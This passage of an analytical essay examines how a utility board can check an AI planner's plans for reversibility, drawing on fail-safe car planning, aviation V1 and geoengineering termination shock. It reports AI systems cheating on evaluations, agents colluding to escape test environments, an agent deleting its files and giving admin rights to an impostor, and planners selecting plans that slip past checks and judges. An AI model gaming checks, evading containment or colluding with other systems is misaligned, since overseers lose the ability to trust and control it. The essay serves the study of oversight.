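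Restarting after a stop can repeat an action. In *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), several processes resumed the same paused run at once, and in most tests each of them carried out the approved action. If the utility's dosing software had this fault, a district could get its resin twice.

### How a car can always keep a way out

Research on self-driving cars comes closest to checking a plan without predicting its outcome. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let a car make a move only if a verifier has found an emergency manoeuvre that works whatever other road users lawfully do.

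Suppose a car follows a van. Both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres apart. The van can brake at 8 m/s² and the car at only 6 m/s². One planning cycle goes like this:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes to keep following the van, on the assumption that the van will probably keep its speed.
2. The verifier works out everywhere the van could be if its driver obeys the traffic rules, including the case in which it brakes as hard as it can, starting now.
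3. It calculates how long the car can carry on before it has to brake. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react.
4. It attaches a braking manoeuvre to the plan at that point, and checks that the manoeuvre avoids every position the van could occupy and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely.
5. The car starts the approved part of the plan. If the verifier approves a new plan with a new emergency manoeuvre in time, the car switches to it. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre it already has.

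In the worst case, the van stops after 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers in the *t* seconds before it brakes:

*20t + 33.3 ≤ 30 + 25, so t ≤ 1.08 seconds*

If the van is still driving normally half a second later, the gap is still 30 metres and the car gets another 1.08 seconds. The verifier doesn't need to predict what the van will do next.

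The car sets off with a verified manoeuvre and replaces it only with another verified one, so it always has one available. This protects the car for a whole journey even though the system looks only three to six seconds ahead, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*.

This method does not depend on the ordinary planner being good or easy to understand, so it suits a reviewer who cannot follow the planner's reasoning. Pek and Althoff tried it in a real BMW with random steering and acceleration commands. In a related study, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), the car carried out only safe movements even when its planner had no information about other traffic. *SanDRA* (2025) puts the same kind of fallback around a language model that makes driving decisions.

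However, the method brings the car to a safe stop partway through its journey and doesn't return it to where it started. The board can use the method only if it is willing to accept a safe state other than the one it started from.

### What has to be known beforehand

The verifier needs three facts in place of a forecast, besides an accurate picture of where everything is now.

Guaranteeing that a fallback is always available requires limits on what can happen. For cars, these limits come from physics and traffic law. TUM's researchers use simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones, so the predicted area contains every position a real car or pedestrian could reach, and some they couldn't. Overestimating this area slows the car somewhat but doesn't make it less safe.

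The verifier also needs a safe state. Standing still works in many places but is a poor choice in the fast lane of a motorway. There, *SanDRA* lets the car end its manoeuvre by following the traffic ahead, using a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct.

Finally, the verifier needs the time the car takes to get there. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses this time as the length of its prediction. The sooner the car can get there, the fewer places the other vehicles could have reached by then, so the verifier can approve more plans without knowing what those vehicles will do.

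The utility could meet all three conditions for step A, the valve software. Its engineers know the highest pressure the pumps can produce, they can put the valves under manual control at today's settings, and this takes them minutes. Step D, publishing the map, fails because there is no safe state to return to after the first download.

### The last moment for stopping

Before every take-off, an airliner's pilots calculate a point of no return, a speed called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the wind and temperature, and the length and condition of the runway. If something serious goes wrong before V1, they brake and stop on the runway. After V1 they normally take off, even with a failed engine, because they can no longer stop in time but can still climb on the remaining power.

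A simplified calculation shows how the limit on stopping works. Suppose an aircraft accelerates at *a* = 2 m/s², travels for 2 seconds at its top speed *v* before the brakes take hold, and then slows at *b* = 3 m/s². On a runway of 2,500 metres, the highest speed from which it can stop satisfies:

*v²/2a + 2v + v²/2b = 2,500*

This gives about 75 metres per second, or 270 km/h. If the runway is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the limit falls to about 230 km/h. A crew that used the dry limit on the wet runway and braked at 270 km/h would need 3,440 metres and would run far past the end of the runway.

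The calculation also includes the lowest speed from which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely. If that speed were 280 km/h and the crew could stop only from 270 km/h or less, an engine failure between those speeds would leave them unable to stop or take off safely. To avoid this, they would have to carry less weight or use a longer runway. A reviewer can check any plan for a similar stage, where a failure would leave no safe way to stop or finish.

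The crew calculates V1 on the ground, so nobody has to work it out in the two or three seconds available when an engine fails. The pilots still have to act on it, and people often fail to use an abort option that is available to them. Perez cites a study of landings in which pilots broke off and went round again, as the rules required, in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. He also describes a man caught in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died.

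The board should therefore not rely on someone having the courage to stop the pumps. Where a gauge can detect the danger, the pumps should stop automatically. Where detecting it takes judgment, the person at the pump should have the authority to stop it without calling a meeting. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

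### When the limits are wrong or there is no safe state

The guarantee for cars holds only while other road users stay within the limits it assumes, which come from the traffic rules. If a driver jumps a red light, the car may hit him. The predictions do adjust when a particular road user misbehaves, and Pek and Althoff point out that after a collision, the car's makers could prove that someone else had broken the rules. That proof would be useful in court, but it would be little help to the utility, whose limits could be exceeded by a chemical reaction rather than by a person who can be sued.

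Widening the limits for safety soon rules out every plan, just as including every possible outcome in the outcome set does. For example, a car that had to allow for any oncoming vehicle swerving into its lane could hardly use a two-way road.

Some plans also pass through states from which no safe state can be reached. Pek and Althoff discuss inevitable collision states, in which a car has not yet hit anything but will, whatever it does. An observer would notice nothing unusual. The utility's mains would be in much the same position the day after a faulty resin hardened. Samples from every tap would be clean, but there would be no way to remove the resin.

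### Who writes the abort plan

The board may well ask the planner to write the abort plan too, since the planner presumably knows best how to dismantle what it has built. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for cars, in which each component that proposes a movement also proposes its own emergency manoeuvre. A separate verifier checks that the manoeuvre avoids a collision under worst-case assumptions, so nobody has to trust the component that proposed it. The same is true of an undo sequence that a program checks by simulation.

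The board has no such verifier for resin. It can treat the planner's abort plan as a draft and require it to be short, because engineers have to understand every step before they can check it. Pek and Althoff similarly ruled out machine learning for generating emergency manoeuvres, arguing that a fallback planner has to be fast and open to inspection. The staff can then rehearse the plan with a harmless dye instead of resin. This would show how long a flush takes and which hydrants stick, but not how firmly the resin clings to rust.

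The abort plan must also work when the planner is off, so the planner's software must not be the only means of opening the flushing valves. The planner should not be able to alter the equipment the abort plan uses, either. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software written to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

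An abort command can do damage if the wrong person can give it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. The utility can let every employee lock the dosing pumps, since a needless stop there does little harm, provided that stopping halfway is safe. It should restrict more tightly who can order the flush, because that sends large amounts of contaminated water through the streets.

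### Plans that are worse half-finished

Stopping a plan halfway is not always safe. A chemical reactor may hold hot, pressurized material mid-reaction, and a sudden loss of cooling or a valve closed at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Perez explains that operators therefore shut such plants down in a fixed order. US law requires a court that halts dangerous work to let it end "in a safe and orderly manner".

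The best-known large-scale case is stratospheric aerosol injection, which is still hypothetical. Aircraft would spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Greenhouse gases stay in the air much longer, and they keep accumulating if emissions continue. If the flights suddenly stopped for good, the warming that the particles had held back would arrive quickly, which climate researchers call termination shock. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had high confidence that a sudden and lasting stop would cause rapid climate change if emissions had remained high.

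The speed of the warming depends mostly on how much the particles were masking. Suppose they masked 1 °C and two thirds of it returned within ten years. Forster and colleagues (2025) estimate that human activity warmed the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade over 2015 to 2024. Adding that warming to the rebound gives about 0.94 °C in one decade, or three and a half times the present rate. Ecosystems and farmers would have far less time to adjust than if nobody had ever released the particles.

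Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people have overrated this danger, because a few powerful countries with spare aircraft could restart the flights after almost any disruption. They would have some time to do so. If the particles decline with an average lifetime of one year, 78 percent remain after three months. But this argument supports the view that the programme would probably continue, which is not much help to a reviewer looking for a way to end it.

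To stop safely, operators would have to reduce the spraying slowly. If the same 1 °C of warming were spread over fifty years, temperatures would rise by 0.2 °C per decade. This abort plan needs aircraft, money and political agreement for half a century after the decision to stop, and the phase-out takes longer as more greenhouse gas accumulates. In the first year, the particles mask very little warming, so operators could stop spraying at once. A reviewer should therefore ask for an abort plan for each stage, not only for the beginning, when it is easiest to write.

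### Stopping the resin midway

Step C has a milder version of the same problem. Sealing half the cracks in a district raises the pressure in old pipes that the resin has not reached, and switching off the dosing pumps would not relieve it. The staff should lower the pumping pressure before the first dose, so they can stop at any point without bursting a main.

The utility can also calculate its own V1. The resin hardens after 48 hours. Suppose crews can dose one kilometre of main per hour and flush one kilometre per hour, the laboratory needs 10 hours to test a sample, the manager on duty needs 2 hours to decide, and the engineers want 6 hours in hand. Because the resin travels with the water and mixes, they treat all of it as being as old as the first dose. For a district with *x* kilometres of main:

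*x + 10 + 2 + x + 6 ≤ 48, so x ≤ 15*

| Hours after the first dose | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 | Dosing ends and staff take the last sample |
| 25 | The laboratory reports |
| 27 | Last moment to begin flushing with the full margin |
| 42 | Flushing ends |
| 48 | The resin hardens |

With 25 kilometres of main, the total is 68 hours. The utility would have passed the point of no return before it could act on the last sample, even though every pump and hydrant worked as planned. It would have to divide the district or hire more crews.

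The abort sequence is short. Staff lock the dosing pumps, tell residents not to drink the water, and bring them clean water by tanker. They close the valves around the district, take the valve software off automatic control so that it cannot restrict the flow, and open the hydrants in a set order. The water goes into tanks, because flushing resin into the river would only move the contamination there. The district stays closed until the utility's own laboratory finds the water clean.

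After hour 27 the margin shrinks, and after hour 33 a full flush can no longer finish in time. A flush started then would wash half-hardened resin through the pipes, and it could lodge in valves and household meters. From that point the safe state becomes clean water at every tap through temporary pipes, so the staff should leave the resin where it is, keep the district closed and lay those pipes.

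This plan depends on the resin taking 48 hours to harden, just as V1 depends on the state of the runway. If the resin hardens in 36 hours in warm summer water, a flush that begins at hour 27 will fail with 6 kilometres still to flush. The utility should measure the hardening time in its own water, at the highest temperature it expects, on the morning of the first dose. The plan helps only with faults that show up in a sample within the first 15 hours. If the resin breaks down in its eighth year, the utility's only abort plan is to close the district and replace the pipes.

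## When the planner selects plans that pass the checks

A resin that breaks down in its eighth year would pass every check the board has. The board could call this bad luck if the planner had chosen the resin without regard to those checks. But suppose the planner drafts thousands of plans, discards those the board would refuse, and submits one of the rest. This removes the faults that the checks can find, so any that remain are ones the checks miss. The planner needn't intend to deceive, and the utility may even have set the planner up this way to save the board's time.

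### Three planners with the same evidence

The board could receive the same plan, with the same evidence of reversibility, from any of three planners. The accurate planner is right about what the staff can undo. The mistaken planner believes, for example, that flushing removes resin of any age, and its error is unrelated to what the board checks. The selecting planner has searched for plans that pass the board's checks.

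| What the board has | Accurate planner | Mistaken planner | Selecting planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's assurance | True | False wherever the planner is wrong | Comes with every plan, so it carries no information |
| A proof from the action model | Confirms the assurance | Catches errors about listed effects | Leaves harm through unlisted effects |
| A reversibility score | Roughly right | Catches familiar mistakes | Probably too high |
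| A clean trial in one district | Confirms the assurance | Makes quick and common faults unlikely | Leaves late and rare faults |
| A reversal the staff have carried out | Confirms the assurance | Shows that this reversal worked | Shows that this reversal worked |

The board rarely knows which kind of planner it has. A single system could be accurate about valves and mistaken about resin, and in both cases select plans that pass the checks. The board should therefore rely most on evidence that is still useful in the case covered by the last column.

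### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose the checks wrongly pass a bad plan with probability 0.001, and the planner tries *N* bad candidates. The chance that at least one passes is:

*1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ*

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one bad plan passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the chance at 1 percent with 5,000 candidates, the board would need checks that miss only about one bad plan in 500,000.

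The calculation assumes that the checks are equally likely to miss each candidate, that the misses are independent, and that the planner can find out which candidates pass. The planner might have a copy of the checks, or the board might let it resubmit without limit.

Dependence among the candidates can help the board or hurt it. If the 5,000 candidates are minor variations on 50 ideas, and all versions of an idea pass or fail together, the chance that a bad plan passes falls to 4.9 percent. But a planner that learns from its failures can do better than independent guessing. Suppose there are three checks, each on a different part of the plan, and a bad plan passes each one time in ten. Independent guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average to pass all three. A planner that sees which check failed can rework only that part, and needs about 30.

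The 99.3 percent is also not the chance that the board receives a bad plan, because good candidates pass too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses how AI systems use a fallible checker to choose among their own answers, splits the chance of success into two factors: the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Trying more candidates raises only the first factor.

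Suppose good plans pass 90 percent of the time and bad plans pass 0.1 percent of the time. If one candidate in ten is good, only 1 percent of the plans that pass are bad. If one in a thousand is good, 53 percent are bad. Searching many candidates therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where a planner that tried only a few would probably have found no plan that passed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models to solve mathematical problems, calls large-scale sampling a "probability amplifier" because it lets wrong solutions survive that a small sample would rarely produce.

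These shares are for a planner that picks at random from the plans that pass. If it instead picks the plan with the greatest promised benefit, the board may do worse, because the promised benefit can often be greater when a plan devotes no resources to staying reversible.

### Why a high score is probably too high

A planner that ranks its candidates by a reversibility score will tend to submit one whose score is too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give an upper limit for this effect when errors average zero over the candidates and large errors are rare. If the errors have a typical size σ, the score of the best of *K* candidates overstates its quality, on average, by at most:

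*σ × √(2 ln K)*

With a typical error of 0.05, the limit is 0.11 for 10 candidates and 0.21 for 5,000. With 5,000 candidates, a plan that deserves 0.60 could therefore pass the threshold of 0.80 that Kang and colleagues used. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, which helps the board. But if the planner adapts its search, the limit applies only if the errors stay just as unpredictable given everything the planner has already seen, which is no longer true once it has learned where the scorer goes wrong.

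### What more judges add

The board could ask several AI systems to judge each plan. If three judges each wrongly pass one bad plan in ten, and their errors are independent, all three pass one in a thousand. Six judges would all pass only one in a million, and the chance that any of 5,000 bad candidates gets through would fall from 99.3 percent to 0.5 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, with informative, independent checkers, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability wanted.

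Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judge which of two answers is better. They summarise *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ by an effective number:

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Ten judges built from five small models had an error correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

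These numbers describe how much averaging the judges reduces random variation, so the board can't use them to calculate how often a bad plan would pass. The tests also used short answers, not engineering plans. Still, the numbers are a good reason not to multiply the judges' error rates together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

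Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make errors more likely. If a misleading plan fools the judge 60 percent of the time, the majority of five runs will approve it 68 percent of the time.

The board also cannot detect an error that all the judges share by studying their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that a plan that deserves its high score can receive the same scores as one that every judge overrates by the same amount. To tell them apart, the board needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the measured result of a reversal.

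### Two cases from the summer of 2026

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

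| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. They differed by a factor of more than 20, even though its staff had designed the tests and could read the model's reasoning. A board that knows only how many checks a plan has passed has less information to judge it by.

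METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The board has the same difficulty when a planner's plans stop failing the checks, because the planner may be making better plans or may only have become better at choosing plans that pass.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments helped one another cheat on a security test. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies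 can no longer guarantee that such agents stay inside their testing environments.

The test was about breaking into computers, so the incident does not show how often a water utility's planner would do anything similar. But it is a reason for the board not to assume that a contained system will stay contained, or that agents in separate environments will act separately.

### Effects that nobody recorded

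Selecting plans that pass the checks tends to shift harm to places the board doesn't monitor. Suppose two drafts of the resin plan are equally effective. One leaves traces of resin in tap water, which the utility samples every day. The other lets resin seep into the ground and reach garden wells that nobody samples. Only the second passes. The staff could later restore every recorded value, and the wells would still be contaminated. An incomplete action model leaves the same gap, but when the planner selects plans that pass, the board should expect the chosen plan's harm to fall within it.

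### Acting through the reviewer's beliefs

The board decides whether to approve a plan and whether to reverse it, so a plan can also succeed by changing what the board believes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations. The debaters, who prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

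People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

The AI lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. The board could therefore limit the planner to a short written case and forbid private conversations with members, though this would still leave it about as persuasive as a well-coached debater. Waiting may also help, since the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later. The participants were paid volunteers chatting about politics, and engineers with time to look things up may be harder to persuade.

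### A reversal that nobody wants

A plan can leave the way back open and make people unwilling to take it:

*chance of reversal = chance that it is possible × chance that the board then orders it*

If these are 95 percent and 10 percent, the plan has less than a 10 percent chance of being reversed when it should be, and none of the board's technical checks would detect this. Suppose the planner suggests using the first savings from the resin to cut every household's water bill, before the health results arrive. Going back would then mean raising everyone's bill. The staff could still flush or replace the mains, but the board would face angry customers across the city.

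People also want to keep a plan that works well, so reluctance to reverse it is not suspicious in itself. To check whether the plan's success explains the reluctance, the board can write down in advance which findings would lead it to reverse the plan. It can then let people who gain nothing from the plan, and have had no contact with the planner, decide whether those findings have occurred. It can also postpone the cut in bills.

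### Having someone else write the way back

The board could give a pipe contractor the plan and a description of the accepted state, withhold the planner's own recovery plan, and ask for a way back to that state. If the contractor can't find one, it may still exist but probably depends on something only the planner knows. If so, the reviewer's side couldn't use it, and the board has a reason to refuse the plan without forecasting its consequences.

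Agreement between the contractor and the planner is weaker evidence, because both may have taken the hardening time from the same faulty data sheet. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI systems to check economic theory, warns that a checker will miss a flaw it shares with the proposer, and that a claim's surviving an attempt to break it is evidence but not proof. The board should pick the contractor after the planner has submitted its plan, so that the planner cannot fit the plan to one firm's habits. A firm that digs up pipes is less likely than another language model to share the planner's mistakes.

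### What a successful rehearsal shows

In a rehearsal, the utility's staff carry out the reversal in one district while the planner is switched off. If they succeed, the board knows that these people, with this equipment, got the district from that state back to an accepted one, what it cost, and how long it took. The board can then compare these figures with the planner's estimates. If the planner predicted two hours and the staff needed nine, the planner's other estimates deserve less trust.

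The rehearsal does not show that the staff could do the same under different starting conditions, in every district at once, or five years later. It also can't reveal changes that nobody measured, or whether the board would give the order.

Repeating the rehearsal builds confidence slowly. After ten successes in a row, the board can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 successes in a row. These figures also assume that the rehearsals resemble real emergencies, and a planner that selects plans that pass the checks may favour those that do well in familiar kinds of rehearsal. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. The board should therefore choose the date and district at random, and have its engineers introduce faults that the planner doesn't know about.

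A failed rehearsal is much more informative than a successful one, because one failure disproves the claim that the staff can always get back. For step C, the staff can rehearse only the flushing of soft resin, and any number of successes would give no evidence about hardened resin.

### Keeping the means of recovery out of reach

Old controllers in a locked store, offline copies of the settings and money in a separate account help against a planner that selects plans that pass the checks, because they stay the same whichever plan it submits. The planner can still choose a plan for which they are useless, such as one that does its harm outside the recovery boundary.

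The store must be out of reach in practice. OpenAI's test environments were supposed to be isolated too, so the board should hire specialists to try to get at the recovery equipment before the plan starts. They should also try indirect routes, such as sending a storekeeper a work order to scrap the old controllers.

### Refusing when evidence is missing

If a missing measurement counts as neutral, the search will favour plans with gaps in their records, because a measurement that nobody took can't fail. The board should therefore count a missing measurement as a failure, as in the staged trial, and accept that it will reject some good plans as a result.

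A mistaken planner needs to know why the board refused its plan to correct its error, but a selecting planner can use the same explanation to get past the check next time. One solution is for the board to explain the results of some checks and keep other checks and their results secret. If a secret check misses one bad plan in a thousand and the board allows only three submissions, the chance that a bad plan gets past that check is about 0.3 percent, even if the planner has privately tried 5,000 drafts. This holds only if the planner can't guess what the secret check looks for and the secret check doesn't miss the same faults as the open checks.

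### Can people check a decisive plan?

In the essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot check an AI's plan for a "pivotal" act before they use it. A pivotal act is one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People would need an AI for such an act only because they could not work out how to do it themselves. The plan would therefore depend on facts they did not know, and they could not use their own knowledge to predict its results. He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner and cannot tell why the air comes out cold.

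Drexler's open agency divides the work so that no single imperfect system has to be right about everything. The selection argument still applies, because the design generates many plans and discards most of them, and more proposals mean more chances for a bad one to get past the critics. The design therefore depends heavily on how independent the critics are.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people can check some claims without understanding how anyone arrived at them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires that the reviewer have a test with a known chance of exposing an error and be able to carry it out correctly. For example, a reviewer can use randomly chosen numbers to check the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), and a wrong answer fails each test at least half the time. After 20 tests, the chance that an error survives is below one in a million.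 Trying 5,000 wrong answers beforehand doesn't help the planner, because the reviewer picks the random numbers afterwards.

Similarly, Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reviewers could switch off the air conditioner and see whether the room warmed up again. They could establish that this effect was reversible without knowing any physics.

But they would not have thought to check the upper atmosphere. Many air conditioners once contained chlorofluorocarbons, and chemists realised only in the 1970s that these gases destroy ozone. Switching the machines off does not bring back the gas that has already leaked. Yudkowsky's strongest point against the checks is that they work when somebody has stated everything that has to be true, and a plan based on unknown facts can do harm that nobody thought to mention. Even where the claim is complete, testing it can take too long. For a timetable with 100 requirements,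 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates that a reviewer who checks one requirement at random each time, and is right 90 percent of the time, needs more than 300 passed checks to meet the paper's standard of evidence.

Yudkowsky also rejects using AI systems to check one another. A critic clever enough to spot the planner's trick might be clever enough to make a deal with the planner, and humans could not take part in the deal or detect it. The July incident makes this concern harder to dismiss, although those agents could exchange messages and were far less capable than the superintelligences he has in mind.

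Drexler's side can answer that the agents in July all benefited from the same cheat. An organisation can reward critics for finding faults, prevent them from communicating, and combine them with simple programs, human engineers and physical tests. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that mixing strong and weak judges adds independent information. Nobody has shown that such arrangements would work against systems much more capable than their designers, so this answer is more convincing for present systems than for the ones Yudkowsky fears.

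Drexler's argument is stronger for the water utility. None of the utility's four steps has to save the world, so the board can proceed one district at a time and refuse the resin if no independent party can find a way to reverse it. If the board refuses, the leaks will continue, but the city has lived with them for years.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when the plan is a pivotal act, and checking for reversibility then helps the reviewer little. Such an act is supposed to prevent something permanently, so it would fail if people could easily reverse it.
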